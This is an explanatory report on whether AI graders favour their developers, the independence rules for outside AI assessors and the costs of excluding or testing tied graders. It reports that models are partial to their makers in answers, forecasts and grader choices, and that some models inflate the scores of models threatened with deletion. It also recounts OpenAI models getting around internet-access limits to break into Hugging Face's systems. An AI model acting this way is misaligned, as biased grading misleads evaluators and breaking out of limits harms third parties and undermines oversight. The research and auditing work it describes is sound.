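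OpenAI and Anthropic could combine the two. OpenAI could run Petri on Claude with graders from neither company, Anthropic could do the same for GPT, and both could publish every transcript. If the scores matched those in the companies' own reports, that would be much better evidence than a label test can provide that Claude's grading of Claude was fair. If they differed, human readers could use the transcripts to work out whether the grader, the auditor or the scenarios had caused the difference.

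## Whether models favour the company that made them

Courts automatically disqualify a judge who owns shares in a party, but an AI grader owns nothing. Its maker's financial interest can affect a grade only through how the company trained the grader or set it up.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) suggests three ways a model could come to favour the company that made it. The company could train or instruct the model to protect it. In February 2025, for example, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that a change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) had blocked sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A company could also do this by accident, for instance by training the model on text by employees who think well of their employer. Finally, a model that knows who made it might learn to protect its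 maker's reputation without anyone intending it. Finke and Casper measured the effect but could not tell which of these causes it.

### How models discuss their makers' scandals

Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The 25 prompts ranged from a request for a summary to a question about whether to boycott the company. An AI grader then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how positive its language was, how much its content favoured the company and how much damaging information it left out. The average of the three ratings is the favourability score, and a higher score means the answer was less critical of the company.

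Some scandals are worse than others, and some models are gentle with everyone. To remove these differences, the researchers fitted this model:

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θ·χ + error

Y is the favourability score and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the answering model, the story, the grader and the prompt. χ is ½ if the story is about the answering model's own company and −½ if it is not, so θ measures the extra favour models show their own company. Suppose xAI's models average 3.2 on xAI's scandals and 2.7 on other companies' scandals, while other companies' models average 2.8 and 2.7 on the same stories. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.1 points, so the extra favour is 0.4 points. Dividing that by the scale's four-point width gives a θ of 0.10.

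The researchers used graders from all seven companies, which let them run a second test on the graders themselves. The table gives both sets of estimates.

| Company | Partiality of its models when answering | Partiality of its graders |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.007 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.001 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.016 |
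| Meta | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.004 |

Of the estimates in both columns, only the first four for answering are statistically significant. xAI's figure is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale and OpenAI's to about 0.14. In one example, the researchers gave Grok 4.3 a blog post describing how Grok had checked Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI, Grok said no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency.

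Part of Anthropic's result may come from Claude models doubting whether the story was real. A keyword search suggested that they expressed this doubt in 22 percent of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of answers about other companies. A model has some reason to doubt news from after its training data ends, but adjusting for this only lowered Anthropic's estimate from 0.047 to 0.045.

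At all four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least partial. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133 and the later V4 Pro scored 0.048. Developers may be getting better at preventing partiality, or newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested.

### Loyal in answers, fair in grades

The second column of the table shows whether a company's graders scored answers about that company's scandals differently than other graders did. Each grader's instructions named the company the story was about. For all four companies whose models were partial to them, the 95 percent interval for the graders lies entirely below the interval for the answers. OpenAI's two intervals are the closest, with an upper limit of 0.017 for its graders and a lower limit of 0.023 for its models' answers.

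A model can defend the company that made it when a user asks about a scandal, yet show no measurable bias when it grades someone else's account of the same scandal. An evaluator who banned Grok as a grader because it makes excuses for xAI would be judging it by how it answers users rather than by how it grades.

The task probably explains much of the difference. A model discussing a scandal decides what to mention, what to leave out and how to frame the rest. A grader in this experiment had a written standard for each prompt. For the boycott question, an answer earned a 1 on content if it recommended a boycott and a 5 if it recommended against one. That leaves the grader little room to favour its developer. The result may not carry over to a grader that picks the better of two answers without such a standard.

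The test could also miss some kinds of bias. A grader that shared xAI's view of a scandal might see a soft answer as balanced and give it a lower favourability score. A grader inclined to defend xAI might accept the soft answer's claims and misjudge it in some other way. Errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Finke and Casper also did not report whether graders favoured answers written by their own company's models, which is what concerns most evaluators. They thought such favouritism unlikely because the graders did not know who had written each answer. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty models respond to a pushy user, used two graders from each of three companies. The graders labelled the models' behaviour without seeing company names. When the researchers removed each company's pair of graders in turn, every statistically significant difference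 between companies' models remained significant. That makes it unlikely that one company's graders created those differences, although the differences may have changed in size.

### Forecasts, advice and disclosure

A model's bias toward its maker could also affect its answers to questions that aren't about the maker's conduct. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. The user mentioned in passing that they were thinking of investing in an AI company, and the researchers varied which company it was.

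On average, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 percentage points lower when the investment was in Anthropic than in another company. The difference was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.2 points more pessimistic when the user mentioned Google.

These figures compare a model's answers about its own company with its answers about others, so they have the same weakness as the row comparison in the four-family tournament. Claude might give a lower figure for Anthropic because it considers Anthropic a steadier company, and a model from another developer might do the same. The analysis by Finke and Casper is stronger because it also compares how different companies' models treat the same story.

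The results of a second question are harder to explain that way. The user quoted a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tagged one company, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI through language models by 2035. Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the tag was Anthropic's, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly. Gemini's estimate was about 3.9 points lower when the tag was Google's, mostly because of one of the three wordings the researchers used. With so few wordings, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which could make Claude look worse than its competitors.

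The researchers then checked whether the models had disclosed the conflict of interest. On the investment question, Claude's reasoning often mentioned a conflict but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. On the question about the post, the reasoning usually did not mention one.

In a third test, the user had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a duller, better-paid one at another, and asked only for relevant research papers. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 percent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a study on how employees can make a dull job more interesting, compared with 15 percent when the user already worked there. Its reasoning mentioned a possible conflict 57.6 percent of the time in the first case and 5.1 percent in the second. The other models' reasoning generally mentioned one less than 1 percent of the time.

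Disclosure didn't guarantee fairness in the scandal experiment either. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them and advised the reader to allow for it, and both were measurably partial. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a grader to disclose when it shouldn't be used.

### A preference that follows the assigned name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that giving a model a false identity usually changes which company it prefers. That should not happen if a company's real interests shaped the model's preferences. The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "hate", and asked them to write one of two names after each. A model that always puts its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones scores 100 percent, and a model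 with no preference scores 50 percent.

Through its public website, GPT-4o strongly favoured GPT over Gemini. Through the API, the connection that software uses to reach a model, the preference vanished. The researchers suspected that the website's system prompt told the model that it was ChatGPT, whereas the API version did not know what it was. When they asked the API version which Claude it was, it readily replied that it was Claude 2.0. They then supplied an identity in one line of the system prompt:

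| What GPT-4o was told through the API | Preference for GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 52.7% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| That it was Gemini | 0.2% |

Preferences for companies also changed with the identity a model was given. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google by 97.9 percent when told that it was ChatGPT, but by only 10 percent when told that it was a competitor's model. Models told that they were "Kingo", made by a company called Ramp AI, then favoured Ramp AI. Both the model and the company were invented, so no financial interest can explain that result.

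Word association differs from grading, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. Each candidate had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and each product ran on one model and not its competitor. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety at an average of 4.77 for the version that ran on GPT and 4.61 for the version that ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12.

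The ratings favoured the option linked to the assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o's ratings did so in all 12 of its tests and Gemini's in eight. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point, but they were consistent. Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect.

For an older model such as GPT-4o, an evaluator could remove much of this bias by leaving the model's name out of the system prompt. This may not work for newer models. The forecasting prompts that Betley and colleagues published did not tell Claude who had made it, yet its reasoning mentioned working for Anthropic.

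### When answers carry company names

Betley and colleagues also tested whether model names affect how coding agents, which are models that can use software tools, grade other models' work. Each agent received a file with four answers to each of ten questions and had to pick the best answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but the file randomly attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A fair grader would pick each label 25 percent of the time.

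Every agent preferred answers labelled as coming from more capable models. Some also showed signs of favouring their own company's models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) picked answers labelled Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent. OpenAI's Codex agent (running GPT-5.4) favoured the GPT-4o label over the Opus 3 label on everyday requests but treated the two equally on proofs.

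When asked separately about everyday requests, Opus 4.7 rated Opus 3 below GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 rated GPT-4o slightly below Opus 3. Each had picked the opposite as a grader, so a belief that the related model was better doesn't fully explain these choices. But an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured the Anthropic labels, although Alibaba gains nothing from Anthropic's success. Some of Claude Code's preference may therefore reflect a favourable view of Anthropic's models that other companies' graders share.

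None of the 1,500 transcripts mentioned the labels as a possible influence. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

*The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 report on coding agents, found less evidence of this bias. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, reviewed 25 pieces of code that the researchers had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude Code rated code attributed to Claude and Codex about equally, and Codex only slightly preferred code attributed to itself.

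The results probably differ partly because the pieces of code varied widely in quality, which gave the reviewers more than a name to judge by. The four answers in the other experiment came from one model and were probably close in quality, so a weak preference for a name could decide the choice. If so, labels distort grading most when the answers are similar in quality.

### Agents that choose the grader

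The strongest company preference in *The Quiet Bundling* appeared when the agents designed evaluations. The researchers gave them 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or reviewing an AI system's safety, and asked them to assign AI models to the role of judge or evaluator. When free to choose, both agents almost always appointed their own company's model. When the instructions recommended the main competitor's model, Codex usually complied, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92 percent of the time.

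The same Opus 4.6 model behaved very differently through the API, outside Claude Code, where it appointed Claude only 7 percent of the time given the same recommendation. A similar gap appeared when the researchers asked for programs that needed an outside AI service and described OpenAI's as better. Claude Code chose Anthropic's service 88 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the plain model.

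Claude Code adds a system prompt and descriptions of optional skills, one of which covers programs that use Anthropic's service. In one transcript, Claude cited that description in its reasoning as a reason to choose Anthropic. The researchers had no such transcript for the appointment of judges, so this explanation is less certain there.

Whatever the cause, the preference depended on the product the company built around the model, which it can change without retraining the model. Testing Opus 4.6 as a grader through the API would not have revealed this preference. An evaluator who asks Claude Code to build a test of several companies' models could get a Claude grader without choosing one, though that grader might still mark fairly. The simplest precaution is to specify the grader in the request and check the finished code.

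Some of these choices may reflect a service's popularity. With no recommendation, the plain Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's service only 22 percent of the time and mostly chose OpenAI's, so Codex's near-total preference for OpenAI isn't necessarily bias towards its developer. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) controlled for popularity in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*. They gave models programming tasks that could use any of several companies' services, such as data storage or messaging, then subtracted how often unaffiliated models chose a company's services from how often that company's own models did.

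Six of the ten affiliated models significantly preferred their maker's products, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When agents built whole ten-file projects, the largest preference was 39.2 points. So a model can favour its maker's products more than their popularity explains, but choosing a supplier is a different task from grading an answer.

### Investors and rivals

A company can have a financial interest in a model it did not build. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. An investor's model may share no training with the model it grades, so any bias due to this financial interest would have to come from the investment alone.

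Some investors compete with the company they partly own, so it is not always obvious whether they gain when that company does well. Suppose Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic (an invented figure). Google would gain about 10 cents if a leaderboard moved a dollar of profit from OpenAI to Anthropic, but would lose about 90 cents if the dollar came from its own Gemini business. A rule that barred Gemini from grading Claude for fear of favouritism would therefore often rest on a mistake about which result benefits Google.

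There is little direct evidence on whether models favour companies tied to their maker by investment. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft, partly because Microsoft's cloud service offers them. But they treated Microsoft's and OpenAI's services as one group, so their results cannot separate favouring an investor from favouring the maker. Finke and Casper could use their existing data to test whether Gemini is gentler on Anthropic's scandals than models from companies with no stake in Anthropic. Since Gemini did not favour even Google, there is little reason to expect it to favour Anthropic much, which Google only partly owns.

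Competitors have the opposite incentive, to mark a rival's model down. In a ranking, this has the same effect as marking one's own model up. The scandal experiment cannot separate the two effects, because a high θ could mean either that xAI's models excuse xAI or that they are unusually hard on everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Pro did some of both when asked whether OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had improperly taken its data justified more regulation. It called the claim unsubstantiated and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of copyrighted material.

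Grading experiments show little sign of hostility towards competitors' models. In the comparison by Petrova and Burden, GPT-5.2 gave Claude models a larger lead over the rest than Claude did. Gemini, whose maker both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, gave them a slightly smaller lead than GPT-5.2 did. None of these gaps fits a simple account in which graders follow their makers' financial interests.

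A strict rule against financial interests would also have to cover rivals. Because the leading developers all compete with one another, the rule would bar all their models from grading one another. A grader's favour also need not depend on which company made a model. Researchers at Berkeley reported in 2026 that models inflated the scores of other models threatened with deletion.

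## Independence rules for outside AI assessors

The emerging rules for outside assessors of AI companies focus on money, jobs and control. An assessor who owns shares in OpenAI must declare them, but the rules treat using an OpenAI model to read the evidence as, at most, a detail of method.

### What AEF-1 covers

The most developed set of rules is AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Its first-named author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit that assesses AI models. Other founding members include METR, SecureBio and Meridian Labs, which took over Petri from Anthropic. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the founders and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

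*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should ideally see its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

The clauses on conflicts of interest are more lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post from 3 December. The assessed company must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Most other ties only require disclosure. Evaluators must declare any stake that a competitor holds in their organisation, and a checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the assessed company or a direct competitor.

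SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write AEF-1 and describes how it applies the standard. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

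The AI Evaluator Forum has since set stricter terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, also rules out payment that depends on the findings, and "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. The table compares how the letter and AEF-1 treat four other ties.

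| Tie | AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company controls the assessor | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A competitor owns part of the assessor | Disclose | Not allowed if the competitor owns or governs the assessor |
| A staff member also works for the company or a competitor | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate |
| A staff member recently left the company, or may soon join it | No specific question | Disclose and mitigate, if it is a potential conflict |

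The letter's five conditions do not mention the AI models an assessor uses, and neither do the clauses of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman quotes. The duty to be open about methods could still cover an AI grader. SecureBio publishes the frameworks, tools and settings behind each evaluation, and a reader would expect these to include the name of any AI grader. Under that duty, an assessor would have to disclose a grader that shares a developer or training lineage with the model it grades, but would not have to test or replace it.

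The letter's ban on significant business might also cover an assessor that spends heavily on Claude, since that assessor is a customer of Anthropic and could lose its discount or its access. But the signatories probably had consulting contracts in mind. A literal reading would cover almost every assessor, because most need the leading companies' models for ordinary work.

Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by the developer or whoever supplies the equipment, and they count the choice of automated scorers as part of the authority to design an evaluation. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access the tests required never achieved more than partial independence.

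By that standard, an assessor that chooses its own grader but rents it from the company under assessment is only partly independent, even if the grader is fair, because the company could withdraw the grader or replace it with a new version halfway through. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have supplied access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An assessor could avoid this dependence by running a downloadable model on its own computers, if one is good enough for the task.

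### Recent jobs, rival investors and donors

Bak-Coleman's main complaint about AEF-1 is that its employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back, and he cites *PNAS*, which asks authors about the 48 months before submission.

He gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o, whose system card lists him as a contributor. A third person left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report assessing OpenAI. The report's checklist does not include his old job.

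In the first example, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section. METR disclosed more than the question required, which reflects well on METR but also shows that the question was too narrow. AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator could report any of these ties under it, but specific questions matter most for evaluators who would prefer not to report them.

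AEF-1 would also allow one AI company to control an evaluator that assesses its competitor, if the evaluator disclosed any shares the controlling company held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

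His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November), traces the funding one step further back, to wealthy investors in AI companies. These investors also fund charities, the charities fund assessors, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. In the second post, he adds that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

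These ties do not show that anyone skewed an assessment, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and how it looks to outsiders. His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail of a conflict. The wording is close to that of the fair-minded observer test in *Porter v Magill*. METR could apply the same test to its software. If it announced that Claude had read most of the transcripts in an assessment of Anthropic, many reasonable outsiders would trust the result less, at least until they saw evidence that Claude had read them fairly.

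People involved with the Forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which prompted the second post. The Forum does not appear to have published a formal reply to either.

Some of his proposals would be hard to apply to graders. The employment question, applied to AI models, would rule out nearly every strong commercial grader, as would a ban on rivals' models. The heart associations' compromise looks more promising, since a grader with ties to a developer could search the evidence and leave the verdict to someone else. But the grader that searches also decides what the others see, so if it leaves out a troubling transcript, nobody can vote on it.

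### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* give the main terms. (Mowshowitz is the newsletter writer thezvi.)

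| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in outline | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
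| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can learn. In many cases it approves each member of the team and chooses which employees they may interview, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

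Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell its readers so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment. The company said it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to interview other employees. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI chose these assessors and acted voluntarily, but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's work looked like contracting. If Goodfire helps OpenAI debug a training run and also reports on its safety, it partly reviews its own work, which American audit law tries to prevent.

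None of the published terms settles which AI models the assessors may use, but confidentiality could. OpenAI is unlikely to let an assessor send unreleased training data to Anthropic or Google for analysis, so the easiest grader to use inside OpenAI is an OpenAI model. A strict rule against graders tied to OpenAI would then leave the assessors with human readers or a downloadable model that OpenAI agrees to run on its own computers.

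If OpenAI's alignment tests use OpenAI graders, Transluce could use its task to check whether those graders favour OpenAI's models. It would need OpenAI to share the grading instructions and individual scores.

### AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. They had six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the investigators could not question the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly.

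Three people had too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

The Mother Jones account does not identify the company that developed the agents. If it was OpenAI, one set of OpenAI models helped judge the conduct of another in an investigation meant to be independent of OpenAI. If it was a competitor, the agents came from a company that could gain from a damaging report. In either case, the human investigators could satisfy every rule on employment and shareholding.

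The faults Greenblatt described are failures of ability, though, and an unrelated agent of similar quality would probably have shown them too. Excluding agents for their ties would not have made the analysis reliable. The investigators most needed an estimate of how much the agents had missed.

Random checks can put an upper limit on an AI assessor's error rate. Suppose that agents clear 10,000 log entries as harmless, and people reread 100 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or some 300 missed entries. If people reread 1,000 and found no mistakes, the limit would fall to about 0.3 percent, or 30 entries.

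These checks find errors from any cause. Investigators could test for favouritism by planting known faults in logs from several companies' models, much as Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in scientific papers. If an OpenAI agent missed more faults in OpenAI's logs than in other companies' logs, and an unrelated agent did not, that would suggest favouritism. Six days leaves little time for such an experiment, so investigators would have to test their agents before an incident.

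### Proposals for embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessment to become permanent. They build on the Hugging Face investigation and on a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. They propose that:

- assessors examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned;
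- assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter;
- they receive the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company explains any refusal;
- the company may remove sensitive information from a report but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors state whether the cuts affect their conclusions;
- serious unresolved problems go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to government.

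The company and the assessors would agree on independence terms in advance. Charnock and colleagues reject a blanket exclusion of people with past ties to AI companies as impractical and undesirable. The people who best understand how a frontier lab works have often worked in one, so the case against excluding them all resembles the case for keeping AI graders that share a developer or training lineage with the model they grade.

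They do suggest vetting staff and imposing cooling-off periods, but to protect the developer's secrets. Such a cooling-off period would stop an assessor from taking those secrets to a competitor. Companies could extend it to jobs at the assessed company, which would also deal with the job talks that Bak-Coleman objects to.

Continuous assessment would make the choice of AI agents more important, because a permanent team would face a constant stream of logs and have to delegate most of the reading to agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The team would also have time to test its agents, and to retest them whenever a developer changed the underlying model.

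Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no assessor depends on a single company. The industry would still be paying for its own inspection. But the fund could also pay for human reviewers and for computers to run an independent grader, both of which assessors now often lack.

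### What the law requires

According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (safety chapter, Appendix 3.5). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is about a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence to expect of such evaluators.

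Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the bill's section on safety frameworks. They must also publish how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

Neither of these clauses mentions the auditor's software. The Illinois wording supports an objection to a grader tied to the developer slightly better, because it requires the audit to be independent. A critic could argue that an audit is not independent if the developer's own model read most of the evidence. The European wording describes the evaluators, so an unconnected firm that used the developer's model could more easily argue that it complied. Both readings are open to dispute.

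In most other places, the law does not require an outside auditor, so the question of the auditor's software hardly arises. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions. Ninety involve self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some count in both groups because the company can choose. Many of the requirements for independence come from older rules on banking and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of companies that supply AI to financial institutions.

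In the White House accord of September 2026, executives of six American companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping that pledge. Without uniform rules, each company can largely decide what independence means, including whether the assessor may use the company's own models to do its reading.

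Regulators in other fields have rules for an assessor's instruments. A November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues on independent verification organisations cites two, one of which is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on validating analytical procedures. A laboratory that measures the amount of a drug in a tablet has to show that its method gives correct and consistent results, for instance by testing samples whose content is already known.

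The other is a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the methods, including computer programs, that companies use to predict how a reactor would behave in an accident. Reactor manufacturers often write these programs themselves. The Commission does not reject a program for that reason, but expects the company to compare its predictions with experimental data and document the errors. A similar rule for AI graders would let an assessor use the developer's own model if the assessor had first tested it on transcripts with known faults, including some from that developer's models.

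## What exclusion and testing each cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of legal rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers fix its content before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. A rule usually costs more to write, since someone has to work out the right limit in advance, but less each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit decisions that come up often.

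Per se exclusion is a rule in this sense, and an instruction to use any grader that is fair enough is a standard. Suppose it takes 300 hours to compile a register of which models descend from which, and one hour to look up a grader. Drafting a standard of fairness takes 20 hours, and testing a grader against it takes 41. The totals are equal at seven decisions (300 + 7 × 1 = 20 + 7 × 41), and beyond that the register takes less time. A grader can mark thousands of answers after one test, so an evaluator faces a new decision only when it adopts a new grader, version or task. That happens often on a busy leaderboard and rarely in a company that checks one product.

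Kaplow also distinguished the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A ban based on company names takes little effort to apply, mainly because it is simple, but that simplicity also causes it to miss distilled models. A numerical limit on measured favouritism is also a rule, since the evaluator sets it in advance, but applying it requires an experiment.

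### The cost of a wrong decision

The hours leave out the harm that bad grades do. A rough comparison needs six quantities:

- p, the probability that the tied grader is seriously biased
- H, the harm from keeping a biased grader
- R, the harm from using a substitute, including any extra mistakes it makes
- T, the cost of the test
- m, the chance that the test misses a serious bias
- f, the chance that the test rejects a fair grader

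Exclusion always costs R. The expected cost of testing is:

T + p × [m × H + (1 − m) × R] + (1 − p) × f × R

The table uses invented values throughout, with p = 0.3, m = 0.2, f = 0.05 and T = 1. The loss from keeping the grader without a test is p × H.

| Situation | H | R | Exclude | Test | Keep untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test, good substitute | 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 30.0 |
| Safety test, weak substitute | 100 | 20 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
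| Leaderboard, fairly good substitute | 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Exclusion leads to by far the smallest loss when the stakes are high and another grader is nearly as good. It is not the best option when the substitute is weak, even in a safety test. With these inputs and H at 100, the two rules lead to equal losses when R is about 9.7. On the leaderboard, testing has barely any net benefit, which may be why many evaluators skip it.

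The answer is sensitive to p, which the experiments do not settle. If only 5 percent of tied graders were seriously biased, testing would cost 2.2 in the first row, almost the same as exclusion. R is also uncertain, and a substitute's reputation is a poor guide to it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a research page from the National University of Singapore, reports that a model's high rating as a chatbot does not predict how well it rejects wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that the substitute has no bias of its own, and coming from a different company does not guarantee that.

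### How many samples a test needs

The value of m depends largely on the size of the test. Suppose an evaluator replaces the related grader on a panel, as in *AURA-Eval*, and the panel's label changes on 14 of 250 samples, equally often in each direction. The measured effect is zero, but the 95 percent interval extends about 2.9 points either side (1.96 × √14 ÷ 250). Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the interval to half a point takes about 8,600 samples:

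250 × (2.93 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 8,600

Adjacent entries on a leaderboard can be about one point apart, so an evaluator who wants to protect the order needs roughly that precision. Few benchmarks are large enough. *AURA-Eval* has 1,249 items, which would give a margin of error of about 1.3 points either side if the items were independent. But the items come from 157 original scenarios, and variations on one scenario probably tend to get similar verdicts, so the true margin would be wider.

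A finding of "no significant bias" therefore often means the test was too small to detect bias. When Awuni and colleagues repeated their tournament with smaller graders and 66 prompts, the Qwen grader's lift was 3.7 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 7.6. An evaluator who ran only that version could have reported no significant favouritism, even though the interval included the 7.6-point lift that the larger Qwen grader showed in the main tournament.

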